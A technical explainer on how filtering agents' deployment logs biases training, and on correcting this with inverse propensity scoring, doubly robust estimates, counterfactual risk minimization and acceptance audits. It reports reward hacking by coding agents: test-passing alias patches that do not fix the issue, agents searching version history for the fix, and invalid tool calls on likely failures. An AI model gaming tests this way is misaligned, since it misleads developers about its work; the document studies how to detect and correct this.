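# Off-policy correction and acceptance audits for models trained on their own deployment traces

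## How filtering deployment logs changes what a model learns

Off-policy correction uses statistics to learn about one way of acting from records of another. An acceptance audit carefully rechecks a random sample of the decisions that let records into a dataset. Both apply to training language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through tasks by writing text and calling tools such as a file editor or a terminal. Developers log what their agents do for real users, keep the records that look successful, and train the next version of the model on them. If the test for success accepts some behavior more often than its results warrant, the next version will show that behavior more often than it should.

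This is easiest to see in coding assistants. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on inputs, outputs, code snippets and context from users of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ who do not opt out. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) reports that this includes outputs the user accepted or modified. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published more about its method. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions users accept or reject.

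### The training loop

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar cycle for Cursor's coding agent, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the deployed checkpoint (a saved version of the model), distills them into reward signals, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The team then runs the updated model against its evaluation suites and deploys it if they find no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, after which the new checkpoint begins to generate the data for its successor.

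In the training loop, a deployed model produces traces, a filter keeps some of them, the developer trains the next model on those, and that model is deployed in turn. A *trace* is the logged record of one episode: the request, the model's outputs and tool calls, and what followed. The *filter* is whatever decides which traces enter training, and may be a user's click, a test suite, a written rule or a second model that acts as judge. It can also rely on indirect signals. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a research framework that trains agents during live use and counts a user repeating a question as dissatisfaction and a passing test as success.

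A *policy* is anything that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model with its sampling settings is a policy. The *logging policy* is the deployed version that produced the traces. The *target policy* is the model the developer is training or evaluating on those traces.

Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely and penalized behavior less likely. A simpler form of the loop drops the rejected traces and fine-tunes the next model to imitate the rest. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as generate-then-filter. The filter may select for a correct final answer, adherence to written principles, or agreement among many samples. Sometimes the model judges its own work, which the survey warns may amplify systematic biases.

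Any step that drops data is part of the filter, even if it seems like routine cleanup. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

### False acceptance and over-acceptance

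Python 3.11 renamed the class EnumMeta to EnumType, and someone filed an issue asking for the same change in the Amaranth library. The single line `EnumType = EnumMeta` adds the new name as an alias without renaming the class, but it passes all 20 of the task's tests because, as Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* announcement points out, they check only that a program can import something called EnumType.

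Suppose a deployed agent writes this patch, the tests pass, and the trace goes into the training set. This is a *false acceptance*, which means the filter accepts a trace that did not do what the user wanted. In reinforcement learning, the filter supplies the reward and is called a *verifier*. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls a falsely accepted response a hack or an accepted error.

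This problem is common. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Snowflake's announcement, used an agent to write plausible but wrong patches for 17,861 coding tasks that had passed the usual validation. On 5,351 of the tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned full reward. The usual validation checks only that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference fix, so it can't detect tests that also accept wrong patches.

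That figure counts tasks on which a wrong patch could pass the tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted wrong patches that a model had written in ordinary attempts. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because the team counted a patch as wrong only when two language models labeled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. Both studies concern test suites for training tasks. A user's approval is a different filter, and its error rate could be higher or lower.

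A single bad trace among thousands has little effect. Problems come from *habits*, recurring behaviors whose share of the traces can grow or shrink from one training round to the next. One such habit is stopping at the first edit that makes the tests pass. That edit is sometimes the right fix but often an alias like the one above.

*Over-acceptance* means that the ratio of a behavior's acceptance rate to its true success rate is higher than the same ratio for other behaviors. The filter distorts the mix of behaviors only when this ratio differs between them. A filter that accepts one and a half times as many traces as really succeed, for every behavior, makes many false acceptances but keeps behaviors in the same proportions as a perfect check would.

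### How a habit's odds grow

Suppose that the next model imitates the accepted traces exactly. Write x for the request and y for what the agent does in response. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the logging policy does y, and let a(x, y) be the acceptance probability, the chance that the filter accepts the resulting trace. By Bayes' rule, the accepted traces for a given request follow the distribution

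π₁(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · a(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate for that request and makes the probabilities sum to one. Whether y was correct does not appear in the formula, except so far as it affects a(x, y).

Now divide the probability of the habit by the probability of everything else. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

new odds of the habit = old odds × (acceptance rate with the habit / acceptance rate without it)

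If the two rates stay constant, each round multiplies the odds by the same ratio, so t rounds multiply them by that ratio to the power t.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved similar results for a slightly different filter. They model a user of an image generator who sees several pictures and keeps one. Here too, the next model's probability for a picture is the current probability times a selection factor. Repeated rounds concentrate the model on whatever the users' choices favor most, and the probability of everything else approaches zero. When the number of candidates is very large, t rounds are equivalent to one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for departing from the original model has a coefficient of 1/t. So a developer who only trains the model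 to imitate approved outputs is still optimizing for approval, and more strongly with each round. A follow-up, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), lets individual preferences fluctuate and reaches the same end state when the fluctuations are set aside.

In a hypothetical example, a deployed agent produces 1,000 traces, and 200 of them show the habit of stopping at the first passing edit. The filter accepts 90% of the traces with the habit and 60% of those without it, while the true success rates are 30% and 60%, respectively. The filter never rejects a good trace.

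| | Traces | Accepted | Truly successful | Falsely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 200 | 180 | 60 | 120 |
| Without the habit | 800 | 480 | 480 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 540 | 120 |

The habit makes up 180 of the 660 accepted traces, so its share rises from 20% to 27% in one round. Its odds grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. At the same rates, its share rises to 36%, 46%, 56% and about 66% over the next four rounds. If the developer had selected on true success, the odds would have halved, and the habit's share would have dropped to 11% after one round.

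Over those five rounds, the acceptance rate rises from 66% to 80% while the true success rate falls from 54% to 40%, so someone who watches only the filter would see no sign of a problem. Moya and colleagues treat this combination of rising reward and falling correctness as the signature of reward hacking.

Over-acceptance does not always make a habit spread, because a habit grows only if the filter accepts it at a higher rate than the alternatives. If the filter accepted the habit 50% of the time instead of 90%, it would still be too lenient, but the habit would shrink to 17% after one round, compared with 11% under an accurate filter.

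Habits can spread much faster than in the example. Training images for coding tasks usually contain the repository's full version history, including the fix. In one of Snowflake's runs, on a model with 9 billion parameters, the share of attempts that searched that history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 training steps. An advantage of just under 4% per step is enough to produce that roughly 1,900-fold rise in the odds. Snowflake used reinforcement learning, so the imitation formula is only a point of comparison here.

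### What the example assumes

Exact imitation is a strong assumption, because it requires unlimited data and a model flexible enough to set the probability of each response independently. A real network shares its parameters among behaviors, so training on one kind of trace also changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues analyze this for reinforcement learning with a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Exact imitation would leave the odds between accepted errors and correct responses unchanged, because the verifier always accepts both. In their analysis, two effects can change these odds. The first always favors accepted errors, in proportion to their current share of accepted responses. The second can raise or lower the odds of accepted errors, depending on whether the update that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors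 over correct responses.

The five-round figure also depends on the acceptance and success rates staying constant. In the example, training changes how often the agent falls back on the habit, but not how skilled it is. This assumption matters because every accepted trace without the habit was correct, so a model that could copy whatever made those traces correct would do better at honest fixes in the next round. The filter would then accept more of them, and the habit's advantage would shrink or even reverse. The one-round figure of 27% does not depend on this assumption.

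Developers also rarely train on accepted traces alone. Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing in data from a fixed reference source every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best available distribution. In the example, if half of each round's data were an unfiltered sample from the original agent, the drift would slow considerably and the habit's share would level off at about 29%, which is still above where it began and far above 11%.

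Real filters also reject good traces. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged in full had a test that rejects some correct fix, for instance because it calls a private helper function that the issue never mentions. Wrong rejections act through the same formula by lowering the acceptance rate of the behavior they affect, so a bad habit can spread just because the filter rejects the honest alternative. The example leaves out wrong rejections for simplicity, as do Moya and colleagues.

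### Three selections

Before a developer knows that a trace is good, the model must produce it, the filter must accept it, and someone must check it. Each of these steps is a separate selection with its own probability, which statisticians call a *propensity*.

The logging policy shapes the data before any filter is applied, because it produces some behaviors often and others rarely. When Cursor updates Tab, the existing samples come from the previous policy, so Jackson and colleagues deploy the new model and collect fresh data, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Developers who must reuse an old log can use importance weighting, which weights each trace by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy, and counterfactual risk minimization, which favors policies whose performance can be estimated from the log with some confidence.

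Inverse propensity scoring corrects for the filter's selection by weighting each kept trace by one over its acceptance probability, which restores the mix of traces from before filtering. In the example, the habit's weighted share is 20%, the same as at the start, whereas selecting on true success would reduce it to 11%.

The remaining selection is in which traces had their true outcome checked. This selection may not be deliberate, since people look into the cases that somebody complained about. The developer in the example can count 180 accepted traces with the habit, but cannot tell from the log that only 60 of them worked. An acceptance audit addresses this selection by applying a more reliable check to traces drawn at random with known probabilities. Some of the designs in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) do this with responses that a weaker verifier has already passed.

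The more reliable check needs its own standard. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, score the reasoning at every turn as well as the final answer, because an agent can reach a correct answer by luck. Any standard has to use information from outside the filter. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a judge model that systematically prefers long answers. Without unbiased human labels for comparison, judging more examples only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

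## Inverse propensity scoring: weighting traces by how likely they were to be kept

Suppose a survey reaches half of a town's retired residents but only a quarter of its working residents. A plain average of the answers would overrepresent retired residents. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects this by weighting each respondent by one divided by the chance of reaching them, so each retired respondent counts as two people and each working respondent as four. The same arithmetic works on a log of agent traces.

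### Deriving the estimator

Let f(x, y) be any number that a developer can attach to a trace, such as 1 if the trace shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. The developer wants the average of f under the target policy π,

V(π) = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) · f(x, y) ]

but has a log of n traces from the logging policy π₀. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, multiply each logged value by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

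V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ, yᵢ) · π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)

This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repeated logs equals the true value. For a given request, behavior y turns up with probability π₀(y | x), so the expected value of one term is

Σ_y π₀(y | x) · [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · f(x, y) = Σ_y π(y | x) · f(x, y)

The logging probability cancels, and averaging over requests gives V(π).

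The correction for the filter works the same way. Let A be 1 if the filter accepts a trace and 0 if it rejects it, so its average is a(x, y). Then A · f(x, y) / a(x, y) has an average of f(x, y). Summing f/a over the accepted traces and dividing by n therefore estimates the average over everything the agent produced. Here n includes the rejected traces, so the developer has to know how many there were. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for movie ratings, where users rate only some films. The proof does not require the selections to be independent of each other.

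To correct for both selections at once, multiply the two factors:

w(x, y) = π(y | x) / [π₀(y | x) · a(x, y)]

In the running example, the old agent shows the habit in 20% of traces. Suppose a candidate model would show it in 10%. Each accepted trace with the habit gets a weight of 0.1/(0.2 × 0.9), or 0.56, and each accepted trace without it gets 0.9/(0.8 × 0.6), or 1.875. The 180 accepted traces with the habit then count as 100 and the 480 without it count as 900, the mix the candidate would produce in 1,000 traces.

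### What the weights do to the habit

A developer who only wants to undo the filter's effect on the next model can leave out the policy ratio and weight each accepted trace by 1/a:

| | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 180 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 200 |
| Without the habit | 480 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 800 |

A model that imitates the weighted traces exactly will show the habit 20% of the time, as its predecessor did. If the developer repeats the correction every round, the share stays at 20%, because the weights stop the filter from amplifying the habit but do nothing to reduce it.

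The weights would also undo the effect of an accurate filter. If the filter accepted 30% of traces with the habit and 60% of the others, matching the true success rates, the weights would be 3.33 and 1.67. The habit's share would again be 20%, instead of the 11% that the filter alone would give. IPS cancels any difference in acceptance rates, even one that reflects a real difference in success rates.

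The correction also depends on estimating acceptance rates from features that distinguish traces with the habit from other traces. A developer who knows only the overall acceptance rate of 66% would give every trace the same weight, and the habit's share would stay at 27%. A loosely related feature helps only a little. Suppose 75% of the traces with the habit make a short edit, compared with 25% of the others. The filter accepts about 73% of short edits and 62% of long ones, and weighting by those rates lowers the habit's share only to 26%. To get back to 20%, the developer must already have noticed the habit, or at least recorded something that separates it from other behavior.

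Many filters are deterministic. A judge model might score each trace and keep those above 0.7, or a test suite might always return the same result for the same patch. Then a(x, y) is 1 for every kept trace and 0 for every rejected one. Each kept trace gets a weight of 1, so trace-level weighting changes nothing.

A developer can still weight traces using group acceptance rates such as 0.9 and 0.6, but this restores only the sizes of the groups. In the running example, the filter accepts all 480 correct traces without the habit and rejects all 320 wrong ones. A weight of 1.67 makes the 480 correct traces count as 800. If the developer then learned the true outcome of every accepted trace and took the weighted average, they would estimate a success rate of 87%, when the agent really succeeded 54% of the time. Leaving out the wrong traces is partly welcome for training, because the model still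 imitates only correct traces among those without the habit.

### Conditions, and how they fail

IPS needs a nonzero probability for every behavior that the target policy might produce. If a filter discards every trace in which the agent changes a database schema, no weight can restore those traces, because there are none to multiply. The logging policy can cause the same problem if it never tries some outputs, or if it always gives the same output for a request, as a model does when it always picks its most likely next token. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that learning can then stay suboptimal however large the log becomes.

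The propensities also have to be correct. If the developer uses an estimate â in place of the true acceptance rate a, the trace's expected contribution is off by a factor of a/â. Estimating the habit's acceptance rate at 0.8 instead of 0.9 would give its 180 accepted traces a total weight of 225, for a share of 22%. A given absolute error changes the contribution far more when the propensity is small. For example, using 0.02 for a true 0.04 doubles it.

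Schnabel and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by estimating propensities from smaller and smaller samples. The weighted estimates were never less accurate than the unweighted average, and for squared error they sometimes beat estimates made with the true propensities. But the test was favorable because the chance of seeing a rating in the simulation depended only on the rating itself, as their estimation method assumed.

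Finally, inverse propensity scoring requires that no unrecorded feature influence both selection and outcome. Suppose half of an agent's users are patient and half are hurried. Patient users accept 90% of its work and also repair its mistakes, so 80% of their tasks end well. Hurried users accept 30%, and 40% of their tasks end well. Within each group, acceptance is unrelated to how the task ends. Out of 1,000 traces split evenly between the groups, 600 end well.

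The log contains 450 accepted traces from patient users, of which 360 end well, and 150 from hurried users, of which 60 end well. If the developer hasn't recorded patience, every trace appears to have an acceptance rate of 60%, and the weighted success rate is (420/0.6)/1,000, or 70%. With patience recorded, the rate is (360/0.9 + 60/0.3)/1,000, or 60%, which is correct. More data would not fix the 70% estimate, but some record of patience, such as how often each user edits the agent's output, might.

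### Where the propensities come from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability π₀(y | x) of everything the agent wrote is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, which the serving software can store as it generates the text. Tool outputs cancel out of the ratio π/π₀, because a tool's response to a given command does not depend on which model issued it.

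The stored probabilities have to include the effect of the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the software samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The less likely token now has a probability of about 0.059. A developer who logged 0.2 would give traces containing that token less than a third of the correct weight. Some settings also exclude unlikely tokens, which violates the nonzero-probability condition.

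If nobody stored the probabilities, a developer can recompute them by running the old model over the logged text, but the results may not match the originals. Even small errors matter, because they multiply across every token in a trace. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the documentation for a feature of the reinforcement learning library verl, explains that identical weights can give different probabilities when the serving and training software use different numerical precision or implementations. The serving software may also be running an older checkpoint than the trainer. According to Li, many implementations treat the trainer's recomputed probabilities as if they were the ones used to generate the text, which can make training collapse. verl instead records the probabilities during generation.

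The probability of the exact text also differs from the probability of a behavior, since an agent can make the same edit with many different explanations. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let Bandit Feedback Pull Continual LLM-Recommender Updates Off Target*, avoid this problem by having their recommender choose from a list of 200 candidate items. It scores each item by the average log-probability of the tokens in the item's description, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, samples an item, and logs the probability of showing that item. An agent working on open-ended tasks has no such list. Its developer can use the probability of the exact text or estimate how often the logging policy shows a recognizable habit on similar requests.

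The probability that a user will approve a trace isn't recorded, so the developer has to estimate it. One way is to fit a model that predicts acceptance from features of the request, the trace and the user. This requires keeping the rejected traces, or at least their features, because acceptance rates can't be estimated from accepted traces alone.

Schnabel and colleagues use two versions of this idea. One is logistic regression on recorded features, which relies on there being no hidden cause. The other lets the chance of seeing a rating depend on the rating itself and uses Bayes' rule:

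P(seen | rating) = P(rating | seen) · P(seen) / P(rating)

The log provides the first two quantities on the right. The last requires a small random sample, because it describes the ratings people would give if they did not choose what to rate. For agent traces, an acceptance audit can provide the equivalent, a random sample with checked outcomes.

### Self-normalized and doubly robust estimates

The weights in an IPS estimate average to one over many logs, but in any single log they may add up to more or less than n. The self-normalized estimator divides by their actual total:

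V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. In return, the estimate always stays within the range of the observed values, and the developer does not need to know how many traces the filter rejected.

A different approach is to fit a model q̂(x, y) that predicts f, and to average its predictions over what the target policy would do. This is the *direct method*. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, explains the trade-off: such models can be badly biased for actions that the log rarely covers, while inverse weights vary a great deal when the logging probability is small. The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

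V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_y π(y | xᵢ) · q̂(xᵢ, y) + wᵢ · (fᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)) ]

The doubly robust estimator adds a correction, computed from the logged traces, to the direct method's prediction. When the log has been filtered, rejected traces have zero weight in the correction but still count in the prediction. The estimator is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right. If the weights are right, the correction cancels the model's errors on average. If the model is right, its prediction errors average to zero, so wrong weights add no bias. The estimator can be biased if both are wrong.

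Suppose the developer has checked every outcome in an unfiltered log of ten traces. The old agent shows the habit 20% of the time, and the candidate would show it 50% of the time. The success rate is 30% with the habit and 60% without it, so the candidate's true success rate is 45%. By chance, the log contains three traces with the habit, one of them successful, and seven without it, four of them successful. The weights are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for traces with the habit and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for those without it. The prediction model overestimates the success rate by ten percentage points for both behaviors, so the direct method alone gives 55%.

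| Estimator | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | (1 × 2.5 + 4 × 0.625) / 10 | 50% |
| Self-normalized | (1 × 2.5 + 4 × 0.625) / (3 × 2.5 + 7 × 0.625) | 42% |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 + [2.5 × (1 − 1.2) + 0.625 × (4 − 4.9)] / 10 | 44% |

One log is weak evidence about which estimator is better. Over many logs of 100 traces, the standard deviation would be 6.0 percentage points for IPS, about 6.1 for the self-normalized estimator, and 5.8 for the doubly robust estimator with an accurate prediction model, so the three are about equally precise. If the success rates were 80% and 90% instead, the standard deviations would be 7.5, 4.8 and 4.8 points, in the same order. When nearly every trace succeeds, most of the noise in IPS comes from variation in the total weight, and both alternatives remove that noise.

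In simulations with recommendation data, the effect of self-normalizing also depended on what was being measured. Schnabel and colleagues found that it reduced the variation in estimates of prediction error but not in estimates of ranking quality. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Raja and Vats, 2025) simulated 1,000 users who each saw five of 200 items, chosen by a policy that strongly favored popular ones. The self-normalized estimates of the click rate varied less than the plain IPS estimates.

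### Results from recommender systems

Recommender systems had this problem long before language-model agents did, because people mostly rate things they chose for themselves. Schnabel and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead an evaluation. They simulated a full table of movie ratings, revealed 5% of it, mostly high ratings, and compared two sets of predictions with true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026. The unweighted average over the revealed ratings put these errors at 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. IPS recovered both true errors.

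They also trained rating models on real data. In a Yahoo dataset, 15,400 users had rated songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them had also rated ten songs picked at random. Weighting the ratings of self-chosen songs reduced the mean squared error on the random ones from 1.891 to 0.989. The team estimated the weights using 5% of the random ratings, so the improvement depended on a little unbiased data. In a second experiment, 290 paid participants shopped for a coat in a simulated store. This time the team estimated the weights from recorded features alone, and the error fell less, from 1.202 to 1.093.

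Kim and colleagues at SK Telecom and KAIST apply weighting to a language model that recommends items and learns from users' responses. They first tried ordinary group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. They rewarded the model for matching items users had clicked and penalized it for matching items they had ignored. Over repeated updates, the rate at which the model reproduced previously clicked items approached 60%. This is the same kind of feedback loop as in the running example, because users could only click on items the earlier model had shown them.

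Anchored Bandit Policy Optimization replaces one of the 16 responses in each group with the item that the user saw. GRPO compares each response with the group's average reward, and the logged item enters that average with a self-normalized weight based on the ratio of its current probability to its logged probability. The model learns only from the other 15 responses, so the weights adjust only the average they are compared with, a much smaller role than in the IPS estimator.

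The team tested the method with simulated feedback on five categories of Amazon reviews and on MovieLens, a set of movie ratings. A recommendation counted as clicked if it matched the user's real next item. Updating a recommender called Rec-R1 with the method raised the share of cases with the right item in the top five from 34.9% to 51.7% for fashion and from 9.7% to 11.2% for movies. For groceries, the share with the right item in first place fell from 10.2% to 9.5%. Adding the weights to the logged items improved results in most categories.

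An online test on a production service ran from February to April 2026. The new method's click rate rose from 7.23% to 7.62%, while that of a conventional recommender with periodic retraining went from 7.13% to 7.09%. Ordinary GRPO had a click rate of 4.20% in April. The February difference between the new method and the conventional recommender could easily have been chance (p = 0.232), but the team reports p < 0.001 for March and April. Those values are probably too small, because the test randomized users but the calculation treated every impression as independent. The test also compared complete methods, so its results don't isolate the effect of the weights.

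In another experiment with known propensities, weighting made no difference. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained a small language model to sort bank customers' messages by choosing one of ten options. The log recorded only whether the chosen option was right. The logging policy mixed the starting model's choices with 10% uniform random sampling, so every option had a nonzero probability. When the model was trained on both right and wrong choices, weighting changed its accuracy by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +0.3. Weighting also made no difference when the model was trained only on the right choices.

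Keeping the wrong choices as negative examples did help, raising accuracy from 90.5% to 93.1% on the first task and from 61.5% to 82.7% on a second, recognizing emotions in text. Both tasks used simulated feedback, and each positive-only result comes from a single training run.

Yuan's result makes sense for this task. Training on both right and wrong choices teaches the model to predict whether each option is correct, which does not depend on how often the logging policy chose that option. Every message has one correct option, so even a model trained only on right choices has the same target with or without weights. But an agent usually has several acceptable ways to handle a request, and when the next model imitates a mix of them, the weights affect how often it uses each one.

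The effect may still be smaller in practice than the formula implies. Yuan cites a 2019 finding by Byrd and Lipton that importance weights lose influence on deep networks as training approaches convergence. That cannot explain the null result here, because training stopped well before convergence.

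## Counterfactual risk minimization: preferring policies the log can judge

Inverse propensity scoring gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's performance, as long as the developer chose that policy without looking at the log. Training breaks this condition. Every setting of a model's parameters is a policy, and the training algorithm searches among them for the one with the best estimate. A policy's estimate can be high because the policy is good, or because the few traces that count heavily in the estimate happened to succeed.

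Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, relate this to the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis that the option with the best estimate does worse, on average, than its estimate. In a large log, even a policy fixed in advance does worse than its estimate about half the time, and picking the policy with the best of many estimates makes that more likely.

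The problem is worst when some estimates are much noisier than others. For example, ten candidate policies might all succeed on 60% of requests. Nine have estimates with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The tenth favors behaviors that are rare in the log, so its estimate has a standard error of 26 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the tenth policy will have the best estimate about 43% of the time, and when it does, that estimate will be about 24 points too high on average.

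Counterfactual risk minimization (CRM), which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced in 2015, makes a policy pay for the uncertainty of its estimate.

### The objective and the bound behind it

Swaminathan and Joachims work with losses, so lower is better. Let the loss δ be −1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The *risk* R(π) is the average loss of policy π, and a risk of −0.6 means a success rate of 60%. Their estimate of the risk is IPS with a cap M on the weights, a step known as clipping:

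R̂_M(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ, where uᵢ = δᵢ · min{M, π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ}

Here pᵢ is the logged probability of the output. Clipping stops a single trace from dominating, at the price of some bias. Because no loss is above zero, this bias can only make a policy look worse than it is. CRM then chooses the policy that minimizes

R̂_M(π) + λ · √(Var(u) / n)

The square root is the standard error of the estimate, and λ sets its weight in the objective. When λ is zero, the objective reduces to clipped IPS.

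In a log of 1,000 traces, suppose policy A has a weight of 2 on 500 traces and policy B has a weight of 100 on ten. Each has zero weight on its remaining traces, and the cap is high enough that it does not change any of the weights.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Traces that count | 500 | 10 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 100 |
| Successes among them | 300 | 7 |
| IPS estimate | −0.60 | −0.70 |
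| Standard error | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| CRM score with λ = 1 | −0.57 | −0.44 |

IPS picks B, while CRM picks A, as it would for any λ above about 0.43. With one fewer success among its ten traces, B would only have tied with A. B may be the better policy, but ten traces are too few to show it.

The form of the penalty comes from a bound on the true risk. For a log of at least 16 traces, with probability at least 1 − γ, every policy in the class satisfies

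R(π) ≤ R̂_M(π) + √(18 · Var(u) · Q / n) + 15 · M · Q / (n − 1)

Q grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishable policies in the class and with the confidence required. The bound holds for all policies at once, so it still applies to whichever one the search picks.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. With only the two policies in the table, 95% confidence and a cap of 100, the last term alone is about 9, although the true risk can never be above 0. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore keep the form of the bound and tune its constants. The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how they compare. Swaminathan and Joachims choose λ by IPS on a held-out quarter of the log, and set M to the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of the logged probabilities.

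### POEM

Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM) applies this objective to a simple kind of policy, one that scores each output with a linear function of its features and turns the scores into probabilities. The standard error depends on all the traces together, but large-scale training computes its updates from small batches. Before each pass through the data, POEM therefore replaces the standard error with an upper bound that has one term per trace and is exact at the current policy. It minimizes the resulting sum with ordinary batch updates, then recomputes the bound and repeats.

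In effect, POEM multiplies each trace's contribution to the update by approximately

1 + λ · (uᵢ − ū) / (s · √n)

where ū and s are the mean and standard deviation of u. A success with a huge weight has a very negative uᵢ, so it pulls less on the model. At λ = 1, each success behind policy B would pull 38% less than under plain IPS, and each success behind policy A 5% less.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each example can have several correct labels. They trained a standard classifier on 5% of the data and used it as the logging policy. For each training example, they sampled a set of labels from this classifier and recorded only how many labels were wrong. They made four passes through the data this way and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example.

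| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Clipped IPS | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Classifier trained on all the true labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

POEM significantly outperformed clipped IPS on every dataset. The penalty cut errors by 22% on TMC but by about 3% or less on the others, so most of the improvement over the logging policy came from weighted feedback alone. The penalty mattered more when training was less stable. With small-batch updates on Scene, clipped IPS barely beat the logging policy, at 1.519, while POEM reached 1.143. Faury and colleagues found similar numbers when they repeated the main comparison over 20 runs.

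These are small linear models with exactly known logging probabilities, an easier setting than that of a language-model agent. In another test, Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy more and more deterministic. POEM's advantage shrank until POEM could only match a policy that always took the logging policy's most likely choice.

### Loss scaling and propensity overfitting

Adding a constant to every loss can ruin the result of learning with an IPS estimate, although it makes no difference in supervised learning. Behaviors missing from the log contribute nothing to the estimate, so they in effect get a loss of zero. This treats them all as failures if success is −1 and failure is 0, but as successes if success is 0 and failure is 1.

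With the second scale, policy A would score 0.40 and policy B 0.30. A policy that avoided everything in the log would beat both with a perfect 0. The variance penalty can't help, because an estimate made entirely of zeros has no variance. A developer who records 0 for accepted traces and a penalty for rejected ones has set exactly this trap. To avoid it, Swaminathan and Joachims rescale every loss to lie between −1 and 0:

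δ′ = (δ − largest possible loss) / (largest possible loss − smallest possible loss)

Too large a λ brings the problem back, since a policy that avoids the log scores 0 on any scale. One suggested check is to keep λ small enough that the logging policy's penalized score stays below zero.

Rescaling allows the opposite failure. Suppose an agent faced 1,000 different requests, chose one of ten equally likely responses each time, and succeeded 300 times. A model that memorizes all 1,000 logged responses gives each a probability of 1, so each has a weight of 10. The estimated risk is −3, which implies a success rate of 300%, but repeating those responses would succeed only 30% of the time. Researchers call it *propensity overfitting* when a model improves its estimate by raising the probability of whatever the log contains.

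In a second paper, Swaminathan and Joachims countered this with the self-normalized estimator, which divides the weighted sum of losses by the total weight. The memorizing model's total weight is 10,000, so its estimate becomes −0.30, which is correct. Self-normalization also removes the scaling trap, because adding a constant to every loss now shifts every policy's estimate by that constant.

Self-normalization doesn't remove all overfitting. A model that memorized only the 300 successful responses would have a self-normalized estimate of −1, or 100% success, whatever it did on the other 700 requests. The developer would need held-out traces to catch this.

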